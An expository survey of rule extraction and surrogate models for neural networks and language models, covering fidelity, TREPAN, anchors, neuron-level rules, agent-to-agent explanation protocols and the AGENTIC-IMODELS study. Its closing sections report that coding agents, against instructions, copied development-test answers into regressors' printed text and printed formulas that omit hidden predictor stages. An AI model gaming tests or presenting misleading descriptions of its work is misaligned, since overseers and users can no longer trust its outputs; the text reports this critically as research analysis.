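A receiver can apply a rule to new applicants, which it can't do with one applicant's importance scores. For example, "Approve anyone with at least two of the three facts" gives an answer for every possible applicant, and anybody can compare those answers with the model's. Rule extraction builds a surrogate from such rules, either as a list of if–then statements or as a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer.

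*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) sorts rule-extraction methods by how they use the model. A black-box method fits rules to the model's inputs and outputs alone, so it works on any model, including one that a company lets outsiders use but not inspect. A weight-reading method uses a network's weights to work out when each unit inside it becomes active, then combines these conditions into rules. Hybrid methods do some of both. Unless a method converts the network exactly into rules, its user needs to measure how well the rules match the model.

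### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Suppose the lender turns g into a decision by approving everyone who scores 2 or more. The model's rule is then "at least 2 of 3". For any surrogate of a model like this,

fidelity under D = Pr[ surrogate(x) = model(x) ], with x drawn from D

where D is a distribution of inputs, such as the lender's past applicants or all eight possible applicants with equal weight.

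Now suppose that among past applicants the postcode flag always matches steady income, so x3 = x1. Only four kinds of applicant occur, and the model rejects (0,0,0) and (0,1,0) and approves (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). The rules "approve if x3" and "approve if x1" both match these decisions, so each has 100% fidelity on this data. Over all eight possible kinds of applicant, each has only 75% fidelity. "Approve if x3" differs from the model on (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), while "approve if x1" differs on (1,0,0) and (0,1,1).

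If the flag matches income with probability p, and low debt has a 50% probability independent of both, either rule has a fidelity of (1 + p)/2. At p = 0.98, fidelity is 99%, and a test on 100 applicants has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no disagreement.

Yet when an applicant's postcode flag changes, the decision always changes under "approve if x3" and never changes under "approve if x1". In the real model, it changes only for applicants who have exactly one of steady income and low debt. A rule with high fidelity on past applicants may therefore misrepresent how the model's output responds when an input changes.

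A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If a model rejects 95% of applicants, the rule "reject everyone" has 95% fidelity but doesn't explain how the model chooses whom to approve. One remedy is to use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and by convention is 0 for a rule that always returns the same answer. On the eight applicants, the rule "approve if x3" has an MCC of 0.5.

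Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares answers with true outcomes. A surrogate's accuracy can differ from the model's by at most 1 − fidelity, since the two give different answers only on that share of cases. But similar accuracy doesn't imply high fidelity. Two models that are both 80% accurate can disagree on 40% of cases if they never make mistakes on the same case.

### TREPAN

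The best-known black-box method is TREPAN, which dates from 1995. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated rule extraction as an ordinary learning problem with an unusual advantage. A program that learns a decision tree from data runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides the examples among more branches. A program that learns from a trained network can make up new inputs and ask the network for the answers. TREPAN builds its tree in these steps:

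1. It passes the training examples through the network and replaces their true outcomes with the network's answers.
2. At each point where the tree may branch (a node), it makes up more inputs if it has too few, and the network labels them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.
3. It finds the single-feature question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions.
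4. It moves on to the node where further questions could do most to raise the tree's fidelity.
5. It stops at a node once it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

TREPAN makes up an input by drawing each feature separately from its values in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the current node. This breaks the correlations between features, much as the interventional version of Shapley values does. For the lender whose postcode flag always matches steady income, TREPAN would make up applicants such as (1,1,0), and the network's outputs would show that "approve if x3" fails. However, some of the made-up applicants may be impossible, and the tree may use some of its questions on them.

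Each question in step 3 has the form "m of n", which asks whether at least m of n listed conditions hold. The search starts from the best single condition and adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It scores each question by the gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer divided by the uncertainty about which branch an input takes. For the lender's model, with all eight applicants equally likely, "x1" has a gain ratio of 0.19, "2 of {x1, x2}" has 0.38 and "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" has 1. The search therefore finds the model's own rule after adding two conditions. A tree that tests one feature per question would need five questions to express the same rule.

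For step 4, TREPAN gives each unexpanded node n a priority:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that half of the inputs reach, with 90% agreement, has a score of 0.05. A node that a tenth of the inputs reach, with 30% agreement, has a score of 0.07, so it is expanded first.

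In step 5, the program queries the network until the probability that fewer than 95% of a node's inputs share an answer falls below 5%. If the true share were 95%, a run of 59 identical answers would occur less than 5% of the time, so it takes few queries to confirm a node whose inputs all get the same answer. The size limit in the experiments was 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, with networks that had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the training data:

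| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

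TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference on the promoters data set was not statistically significant. So the network had learned something C4.5 missed in the same data, and a small tree could represent much of it. If the tree is good enough, a lender may prefer to use it instead of the network. This is close to Cynthia Rudin's case against post hoc explanation.

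The trees are less impressive as explanations of the networks. The heart-disease data cover 303 patients, so 94.1% fidelity means the tree and the network disagreed about roughly 18 of them. For promoters, the tree's accuracy is higher than its fidelity, so it matched the true answers more often than it matched the network. The fidelity figures also come from real test cases, in which the correlations between features are intact, so they don't show how well the trees match the networks on the made-up inputs TREPAN used to build the trees.

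Craven and Shavlik measured readability by the size of the tree and did not test it with people. Tree size can understate complexity, because one m-of-n question may contain a lot of logic. For example, "5 of 9" asks whether at least five of nine conditions hold. It counts as one question, or as nine symbols on their stricter measure, but 126 different sets of five conditions satisfy it.

### Rules for one decision and rules for a policy

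An anchor is a local rule: a short list of conditions that is enough, nearly always, to produce the model's output for the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, introduced anchors in 2018. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as a response to LIME's low fidelity where a model is highly non-linear. Two quantities define a good anchor:

- Precision: among inputs that meet the conditions, the share for which the model gives the same output as for the original input.
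- Coverage: the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

The user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and the program looks for the conditions that reach it with the widest coverage. It adds conditions one at a time and estimates precision by running the model on altered copies of the input. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), "steady income and low debt" has a precision of 100% and covers 25% of the eight applicants. "Steady income" alone covers 50%, but its precision is only 75%.

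An anchor's scope is clearer than that of LIME's coefficients, because the rule doesn't cover applicants who don't meet its conditions. But precision, like fidelity, depends on the distribution of applicants. Among applicants whose postcode flag always matches their income, "steady income" and "postcode flag" both have a precision of 100%, so both are valid anchors for the same decision.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, extracts a decision tree from a policy, meaning a model that chooses one action after another in a game or control task. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, had already applied TREPAN to a network that controlled elevators. Extracting rules from a policy is difficult because the surrogate's actions determine its next inputs. If its errors are independent, a tree that matches the network on 99% of steps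 has only a 37% chance of matching it for 100 steps in a row. One wrong move may also lead to situations that the network never encountered.

VIPER lets the tree act, records the situations it encounters and the action the network would choose in each, and fits a new tree to the enlarged collection. It gives more weight to situations where a bad action would do more harm, so the tree may differ from the network where the choice hardly matters. Small trees also make it easier to prove properties of their behavior. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that provably never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, but the guarantee extends to the network only if the two agree in every situation.

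### Rule length and fidelity

For some networks, a program can reach 100% fidelity on every possible input. Nguyen and colleagues do this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their method, EC-DT, builds a tree that checks each unit in turn, and every path through the tree ends in one such sum.

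For example, a network can test whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is true by computing ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). The two units have four possible on/off patterns. They can't both be on, because x1 and x2 can't each be greater than the other, so the program deletes that pattern, which leaves three rules.

The number of possible patterns of active and inactive units doubles with each unit. A layer of 40 units has about 1.1 trillion, although many may be contradictory. Each remaining pattern gives a rule, which is a list of inequalities that may involve every input, so the rules can be exact but no easier to read than the weights. Designers can avoid this by building networks that convert exactly into short formulas, but they must choose that design before training. Nguyen and colleagues also offer a hybrid method called Extended C-Net, which fits an ordinary decision tree to the values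 in the network's last hidden layer and then translates the tree's conditions back into conditions on the inputs. This produces a shorter set of rules, but they are not guaranteed to match the network exactly.

How much fidelity a short set of rules loses depends on which conditions the rules may use. Suppose a model approves an applicant whenever income exceeds debt, with both on a scale from 0 to 1 and all combinations equally likely. A tree that tests one feature at a time can't express this comparison, so it has to approximate a diagonal boundary by a staircase. If it divides income into k equal bands and uses the best debt threshold in each, it has 2k rules and

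fidelity = 1 − 1/(4k)

Suppose a model checks only whether income exceeds debt, and rules that test one feature at a time match its output in 75% of cases with two rules, 95% with ten and 99% with fifty. No finite number of these rules matches the model in every case, but the single rule "income exceeds debt" does if a condition may compare two features. A long extracted rule set may therefore mean that the model is complicated, or only that the rules lack a suitable type of condition.

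Shortening the set of rules also affects some people more than others. A program that removes whichever rule lowers fidelity least will tend to remove rules about rare cases. Removing a rule that covers 1% of applicants can lower fidelity by at most one percentage point, however badly the remaining rules describe how the model treats those applicants.

### Rules for attention features in a language model

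Language models pose a problem that TREPAN didn't face, because their inputs are long strings of text with no ready list of features from which to build rules. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) took features from inside the model. They studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. For each head, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the head's output down into 2,048 features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common.

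Friedman and colleagues instead computed from the weights how features of the head's input produce each output feature. Two numbers matter for a pair of words. The attention score measures how strongly the current word draws on the earlier one, and the value score measures how far the earlier word then raises or lowers the output feature. These scores give three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one word follows another at any distance. One feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If".
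- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a third word is present. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

Absence rules arise because a head's attention always adds up to 1. In the web-address example, "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 versus 0.079) but a value score just below zero, so it takes attention away from the symbol that activates the feature. Someone who reads only the texts that activate the feature will miss this, because those texts don't contain "twitter".

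The head's input has 24,576 possible features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient computed on a small set of texts. They tested the skip-gram rules on 100 features per head, checking whether the rules could distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that don't.

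Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. The approximation is worse in higher layers, where features also need more rules. Absence rules are common even in the first layer, although the paper puts their share at over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. To test whether absence rules are causal, they added the suppressing word to the start of suitable texts one to four times. Activation fell further with each copy.

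However, the test of the skip-gram rules is lenient. It used the texts that activated a feature most strongly and a random sample of texts that did not activate it at all. A random text will rarely contain a Twitter address, so a rule that leaves out the exception for "twitter" scores almost as well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test favours rules that match the activating texts over rules that avoid false positives. A harder test would include texts that match a rule but do not activate the feature.

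Even accurate rules of this kind cover a small part of the model. They describe the output of single attention heads and leave out the other main type of layer, which processes each word position separately. Above the first layer, a rule's conditions no longer correspond to particular words, so someone still has to interpret them. There are also many rules to read, since each head has 2,048 features and one feature can have a hundred rules.

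### Rules tied to neurons

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, attach rules to parts of a model by intervention. Their system, MechaRule, looks for individual neurons that the model needs for a task, then for a rule that predicts when it needs them. By a neuron they mean a single number in the output of one of the model's layers. One of their main tasks was arithmetic with whole numbers up to 299, for which they used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and the older GPT-J. MechaRule works in four stages:

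1. A language model compares problems that the target model solved with ones that it got wrong, and proposes yes/no conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A SHAP-based program combines them into rules that predict success.
2. The system picks representative problems and uses a fast gradient-based attribution method to make a shortlist of neurons, about 43,000 in the main arithmetic runs.
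3. It replaces the values of whole groups of neurons with their averages. If this changes few answers, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half, until it reaches single neurons that change at least about 20% of the answers, either where a rule from stage 1 applies or where it doesn't.
4. For each neuron it has found, it extracts a rule that predicts which answers will change.

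Searching by groups takes far fewer tests than checking every neuron separately. It can find one important neuron among 1,024 in at most 21 tests, as long as replacing any group that contains the neuron has a visible effect. Sovrano and colleagues compared the search with exhaustive testing of the same shortlists. Over all completed comparisons, it needed 2.14% as many tests on average, and found 97.0% of the neurons with the strongest effects but only 66.0% of the total.

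In the arithmetic results, the search found 456 of the 596 neurons whose replacement turns correct answers into wrong ones, but only 24 of the 207 whose replacement turns wrong answers into correct ones. Replacing a large group usually damages the model's arithmetic, which can hide a single neuron whose replacement would help.

MechaRule found 1,749 neurons across the main experiments and produced a rule with an MCC of at least 0.70 on held-out data for 399 of them. An MCC of 0.70 corresponds to 85% agreement if the answer changes in half of cases and both kinds of error are equally common. For most of the neurons, MechaRule could show that the model depended on them but could not give a good rule for when it did.

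To test whether the rules from stage 1 helped, Sovrano and colleagues ran the later stages with fake rules made by shuffling the success labels. This still gave 124 neurons with good rules. Dividing the problems by similarity inside the model, without any rule, gave 342. The real rules clearly beat the fake ones but improved on the rule-free division by only about a sixth.

On arithmetic, 114 of the larger Qwen2 model's 135 neurons got a rule that passed on held-out data, but only 41 did when the system chose and scored the rules on all of the data. The second test should be easier because it scores rules on the data used to choose them, so the lower count is odd and the figure of 114 warrants some caution.

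MechaRule also checks its own attribution step, which on its own would have pointed to the wrong part of the larger Qwen2 model. Of the 50 neurons with the highest attribution scores for arithmetic, 37 were in layer 27, near the model's output, and none were in layers 3 or 4. But 42 of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects when replaced were in layers 3 and 4.

A smaller experiment used HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another that contains similar words. The larger Qwen2 model got 61.5% of 1,024 examples right, and the rules for 23 of its neurons passed on held-out data. Sovrano and colleagues had to replace values while the model processed the prompt as well as while it generated its answer, because they found no reliable neurons when they intervened on the answer alone. GPT-J got none of the examples right. It solved only 2.0% of the arithmetic problems, so the rules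 about its correct answers cover only a small part of its behaviour.

A rule from MechaRule predicts when an answer will change if someone replaces one neuron's value. This is evidence that the model needs the neuron for those answers. It doesn't show that the neuron is sufficient, or that the model follows the rule when it adds two numbers. The replacement value is also artificial, and later layers may react to it in ways they never would in normal use.

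### A formula for medical predictions

A surrogate for a language model can be much simpler if it covers only one narrow question. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) made up 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions from 2023 and 2024, ten times each for every patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They then fitted a linear formula to each model's answers. Diabetes adds 14.6 percentage points to the risk in GPT-4's formula, 8.3 in Claude's and 4.9 in Gemini's.

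In a second experiment, they asked GPT-4, Claude and Gemini to estimate kidney function from age, sex, race and a blood test. Doctors once used an equation that multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Medical societies have since abandoned this practice because it has no scientific basis and can hide kidney disease. The multiplier fitted to the models' estimates was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

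The kidney result is good evidence because Han and colleagues drew each patient's race independently of the other facts. The multiplier therefore estimates the average effect of changing race alone, as in a randomised experiment, even if the formula fits individual patients badly. Asking a model whether it adjusts for race could not establish the size of the effect.

The cardiovascular formulas are weaker as explanations of single predictions. They account for between 68.3% and 87.6% of the variation in the models' answers. They can also give impossible results. GPT-4's formula gives a risk of about −11% for a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has blood pressure of 120/80 and normal blood tests. This is partly because independent sampling produces implausible patients, such as diabetics with normal blood sugar, who count as much in the fit as realistic ones.

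Han and colleagues argue that their formulas are relevant because they predict real disease. Among 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a health study, GPT-4's formula ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard risk calculators did. It scored 0.736 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, 0.010 above the better calculator. But this result doesn't measure fidelity, because it compares the formula's predictions with actual disease rather than with GPT-4.

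They also see an advantage in the formulas' smooth, consistent estimates, since the language models' own answers cluster around certain values. Smooth estimates may be better for a doctor who wants a risk calculator, but the formula leaves out the clustering, which is part of the behaviour that somebody studying GPT-4 wants to understand.

Some of the coefficients that look like warning signs are also very small. In Gemini's formula, the risk falls as uric acid rises, contrary to medical evidence, and Han and colleagues take this as a sign of inaccurate knowledge. But the effect is 0.046 percentage points per unit, which would hardly matter to any patient. With 200,000 answers per model, even a tiny coefficient can be statistically significant. The ten answers about one patient are often nearly identical, so treating them as independent in the regression would overstate its precision.

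## Writing a model out for another AI system to read

A program can use a rule only if the rule is in a format it can process. For a neural network that doesn't take text as input, somebody has to convert a rule such as "approve anyone with at least two of the three facts" into weights. A language model can read the sentence but may still apply it wrongly or make a mistake in the arithmetic. Researchers have tried both kinds of system, and several ways of checking whether the system received the rule correctly.

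### Passing rules between neural networks

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2022), in *Fusing Interpretable Knowledge of Neural Network Learning Agents For Swarm-Guidance*, built a system in which one network helps another through rules. Their main test was a simulated shepherd that has to drive a flock to a target. The shepherd's network receives four numbers (the distance and direction of the flock from the shepherd, and of the target from the flock) and picks one of five directions. One agent learned in a simple environment and another in a harder one. The first agent then had to cope with a third environment, harder still, with help from the second. The system works in five steps:

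1. Extraction: EC-DT, the exact conversion of ReLU networks described earlier, turns both networks into rules. Each rule covers one region of the possible inputs and gives the network's decision there.
2. Assessment: both networks run on samples from the new environment. The system keeps a sender's rule if the sender performs better in that rule's region than the receiver does in a region of its own.
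3. Integration: where the two regions overlap, the system merges their conditions and drops any that are redundant.
4. Conversion back: each condition is a linear inequality, and its coefficients become the starting weights of one hidden unit in a new network.
5. Retraining: the new network practises in the new environment. In one version, it practises most in situations close to those where the rules led to failure.

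The comparison in step 2 is rough because the two regions can contain different situations. A sender's rule that covers only easy situations may look better than a receiver's rule that covers hard ones.

Nguyen and colleagues trained ten networks with each method and tested them in the third environment. Two of the rival methods, A2T and MULTIPOLAR, combine the old networks' outputs directly, without rules.

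| Method | Average success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 52.3% | 27.0 |
| A2T | 74.8% | 15.3 |
| MULTIPOLAR | 84.2% | 6.6 |
| Rules, ordinary retraining | 82.9% | 20.2 |
| Rules, retraining focused on weak regions | 95.6% | 4.8 |

Passing on rules was clearly better than starting from scratch, but it beat MULTIPOLAR only with the focused retraining. The rules helped with that retraining by marking the regions where the agent failed. But MULTIPOLAR got no similar extra practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 11-point gain depends on having rules. The version that beat MULTIPOLAR also took about 14.5% longer to train, and its successful runs needed 305 steps on average instead of 257.

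A person could also use the rules to find a fault. A map of the merged rules showed that they drove the flock southwest, into an obstacle in the third environment. However, retraining changes the network's weights, so rules inspected beforehand may no longer describe the finished agent. Checking that agent requires extracting its rules again.

### Comparing two agents' explanations

In the shepherding system, a rule counts as good if it improves performance. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* proposes a different test, in which agents compare their explanations. One agent sends a prediction about a case and an explanation for it. The other works out its own prediction and explanation, then applies two functions: MATCH decides whether the predictions match, and AGREE decides whether the explanations agree. The results determine its reply:

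| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| Predictions don't match | Revise or refute | Reject |

An agent replies "revise" if it can change its model so that its new prediction and explanation both agree with the message, and "refute" if it can't. The exchange counts as intelligible to an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects.

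The designer has to define AGREE. For logical rules, one option is to count two rules as agreeing when each is at least as general as the other, so "steady income and low debt" agrees with "low debt and steady income". Explanations in ordinary language are harder to compare, and the designer may need to train another model to do it.

In one of the paper's case studies, a radiologist assessed a program's predictions about Covid-19, and its explanations of them, for 30 chest X-rays. In 17 cases, the prediction was correct and the explanation sufficient. In four others, the prediction was correct but the radiologist found the explanation incomplete or wrong, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. In another case study, a pathologist without programming skills refuted explanations given by PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory reports, and supplied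 corrections. The program's rule set grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days.

These exchanges can reveal a disagreement, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. AGREE compares the two explanations only with each other, not with what either model computes. Suppose the postcode flag always matches steady income. Two loan-scoring agents that both approve an applicant and give "steady income" as the reason will ratify each other even if both use the flag instead.

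In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) tried the protocol with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as one agent and either a human chemist or a database of experts' answers as the other. The tasks were to diagnose X-rays and to plan the synthesis of drug molecules. A scheduler called the agents in turn, and they communicated only through a shared database, which *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes as the protocol's communication channel. The system usually used a second language model to decide whether two written explanations agreed.

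In the main experiments, 19 of the 20 X-ray sessions and 18 of the 20 drug sessions were intelligible in both directions. But this version of the protocol is more lenient than the original. An agent's reply can count as "revise" if its answer has changed, even if the new answer still disagrees with the message. Agents also can't reject anything until they have exchanged a set number of messages.

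In the main experiments, Claude revised its prediction only when this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Mestha and colleagues dropped this requirement in further sessions with two chemists, and found that a session could then count as intelligible to Claude even if Claude's performance did not improve. A count of "revise" replies may therefore reflect only a language model's tendency to change its answer when somebody objects.

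### Testing whether a language model can use a printed model

A more direct check is to ask the receiver questions about the model and mark the answers. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, do this for regressors, which are models that predict a number. AI agents now carry out a growing share of data analysis, but mostly with tools designed for people, whose charts and long tables can be hard for an agent to use. Singh and colleagues therefore search for regressors that predict accurately and also print themselves as text that a language model can work with. One of their tests runs as follows:

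1. A program generates data from a known function, such as y = 3·x0 + 2·x1 plus random noise, along with an irrelevant feature, x2.
2. It fits a regressor to the data.
3. The regressor prints a description of itself. An ordinary linear model might print y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01.
4. A language model receives only this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x0 is 2 and the other features are 0.
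5. A grader marks the answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for numerical answers.

Here the printed formula gives 5.97. A regressor's score is the share of tests that the language model passes. Singh and colleagues randomly held out 157 of the 200 tests and used the other 43 in development. The tests include questions about which features matter, how the prediction responds to a change, and which input would produce a given output.

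The score resembles simulatability, but it doesn't subtract what the receiver could have achieved without the text, so lucky guesses count. It also depends on how well the receiver does arithmetic. In the development tests, across all the regressors, the language model correctly named the most important feature 97% of the time, but correctly predicted the output of a model with twelve active features only 24% of the time. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the printed linear formula contains everything needed to find the input for a target output, but the language model gets the input wrong.

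Small differences between questions can also affect the pass rate. It was 87% on a development test about identifying features with a negligible effect, but 7% on three held-out tests about finding the one feature with no effect.

### Evolving regressors with better text

Singh and colleagues had a coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, search for better regressors. The agent rewrites a regressor's code, runs the 43 development tests and an accuracy evaluation on 65 data sets, looks at the results and tries again. Accuracy is a model's average rank among all the models, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Nine runs produced 467 new regressors, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing ones. The receiver in these runs was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

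| Regressor | Accuracy rank (lower is better) | Share of held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tables | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary least squares, a plain linear fit | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.69 |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The existing regressors were either accurate or had text that GPT-4o could readily use, but not both. HingeEBM appears to avoid this trade-off, since it was nearly as accurate as TabPFN and its text scored slightly higher than a plain linear formula. The evolved models from one run also kept their advantage on 16 new data sets.

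The ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues highlight commonly limit the length of their text, for example by capping the depth of a tree or the number of features in a formula. By contrast, the printout of an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an accurate existing model that adds up a learned curve for each feature, grows with the data.

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a newer and stricter OpenAI model, to re-test 41 models from one run. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's but were mostly lower. TabPFN and the EBM fell to about 0, and HingeEBM passed 50% of the tests. When the text lacked the necessary information, GPT-5.4 often declined to answer, while GPT-4o sometimes answered anyway and was occasionally right. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient than GPT-4o, and its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85.

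According to the paper's text, the GPT-5.4 re-test used the 43 development tests, but according to a figure caption, it used the held-out ones. In a separate search that used GPT-5.4 as the receiver throughout, GPT-5.4 passed 69% of the held-out tests when reading ordinary least squares and 71% to 73% when reading the highest-scoring evolved models. If HingeEBM's 50% also comes from the held-out tests, GPT-5.4 did worse with HingeEBM's text than with a plain linear formula.

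### Do the evolved models help with real analysis?

Singh and colleagues also gave ten of the evolved regressors to four data-analysis agents, as a software package with instructions. The agents worked on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 data sets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o compared each agent's work with the experts' and marked it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. The table shows the average marks:

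| Data-analysis agent | Standard tools | With the evolved package | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Merely telling an agent to use a particular package might change how it works, so Singh and colleagues used the same prompt to recommend each of two established packages of interpretable models. The two Copilot agents' marks changed by −2.4% to +3.4%. Codex's marks rose by 2.7% and 2.8%, about a third of its gain with the evolved package.

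These controls are good evidence that the recommendation alone doesn't explain the large gains. They don't show how much the printed text contributed, because the evolved package also differs from the others in its predictors and instructions. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same predictors and instructions and vary only the text. Singh and colleagues also mention a strong correlation between held-out test scores and performance in later analysis, but give no figure.

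Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it may introduce bias, though they argue that having the experts' analysis makes the judge's task easier. GPT-4o was also the receiver during the main searches, so the evolved printouts, and analyses that borrow from them, may suit it particularly well. Marks from human experts on a sample of the analyses would help to check for this bias. Singh and colleagues also wrongly report an improvement on all 13 data sets for every agent. Their detailed scores show Copilot with Sonnet falling from 7.9 to 7.7 on a data set about California schools.

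On a mortgage lending data set, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the score for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. The task requires the agent to know about lending, and the judge compares the agent's conclusions with experts' conclusions about the data. BLADE measures whether the printed text is useful, but it doesn't test faithfulness because nobody checks whether the coefficients describe how HingeEBM makes its predictions.

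### Printed answers to the tests

The coding agents could see the development tests. They were instructed not to write out the answers without building a model, but some of the evolved regressors contained the answers in their printed text, a clear case of label leakage. The leakage was most prominent in the Codex run with the highest reasoning setting.

The held-out tests can expose this because answers to the old questions help little with new ones. The regressors with copied answers scored well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out tests. The results in the table above come from held-out tests, so copied answers to the development tests are unlikely to explain HingeEBM's score.

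Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of scores after excluding the suspicious models. But they identified those models by the gap between their two scores, and removing points with large gaps tends to raise a correlation. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the development tests work when a coding agent is free to exploit them.

For future searches, they suggest running the tests through an interface that hides the questions and expected answers from the coding agent. Another check is to fit the same regressor to data from a different function. If the printed answers stay the same, they can't be describing the fitted model.

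### Printed formulas and hidden predictors

Held-out tests are less useful against a mismatch between the text and the predictor. In eight of the ten highlighted models, the coding agent optimised the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM is the clearest case. It makes its predictions in two stages:

1. It fits a formula with bends in it. Each bend, or hinge, is a term such as max(0, x − t), which is 0 until x reaches t and then rises in a straight line.
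2. If enough of the variation in the data remains unexplained, it fits an EBM to what is left and adds the result to the formula's prediction.

The printed text leaves out stage 2 and reduces stage 1 to a single slope for each feature. For example, if the formula for one feature is 0.3·x + 1.2·max(0, x), its slope is 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above. HingeEBM adds the two coefficients and prints 1.5·x, which is wrong for every negative x. In general, the printed slopes match stage 1 only above the highest bend.

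Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to data in which the feature x2 has exactly this effect. The model printed:

y = 1.9688·x0 + 0.5194·x1 + 1.5351·x2 − 0.1190

A receiver that relies on this formula will conclude that raising x2 from −1 to 0 adds about 1.5 to the prediction. The same change adds 0.3 in the function that generated the data, and Singh and colleagues say the hidden EBM captures this change of slope. They describe the printed 1.54 as approximating the average effect of x2, but the average slope is about 0.9 if x2 is below zero as often as above it. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", a standard linear method that HingeEBM doesn't use.

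The mismatch also casts doubt on HingeEBM's combination of high accuracy and readable text. Many of the tests use simple linear data, on which the formula leaves little unexplained and stage 2 may never start, so the printed text can be close to the truth. On the more complicated data sets in the accuracy evaluation, stage 2 is more likely to run and improve the predictions, but the text still omits it. HingeEBM may therefore score well on the tests because the text is nearly complete in those cases, while its accuracy rank may depend on a stage that the text leaves out.

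Other evolved models have the same structure. RidgeRFResid prints a linear equation, but its predictions also include the output of 100 hidden decision trees, multiplied by 0.6. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which had the highest test score of the ten, predicts batches of cases with a large collection of trees and displays a short formula fitted to imitate them. The formula is a surrogate, but Singh and colleagues don't report its fidelity.

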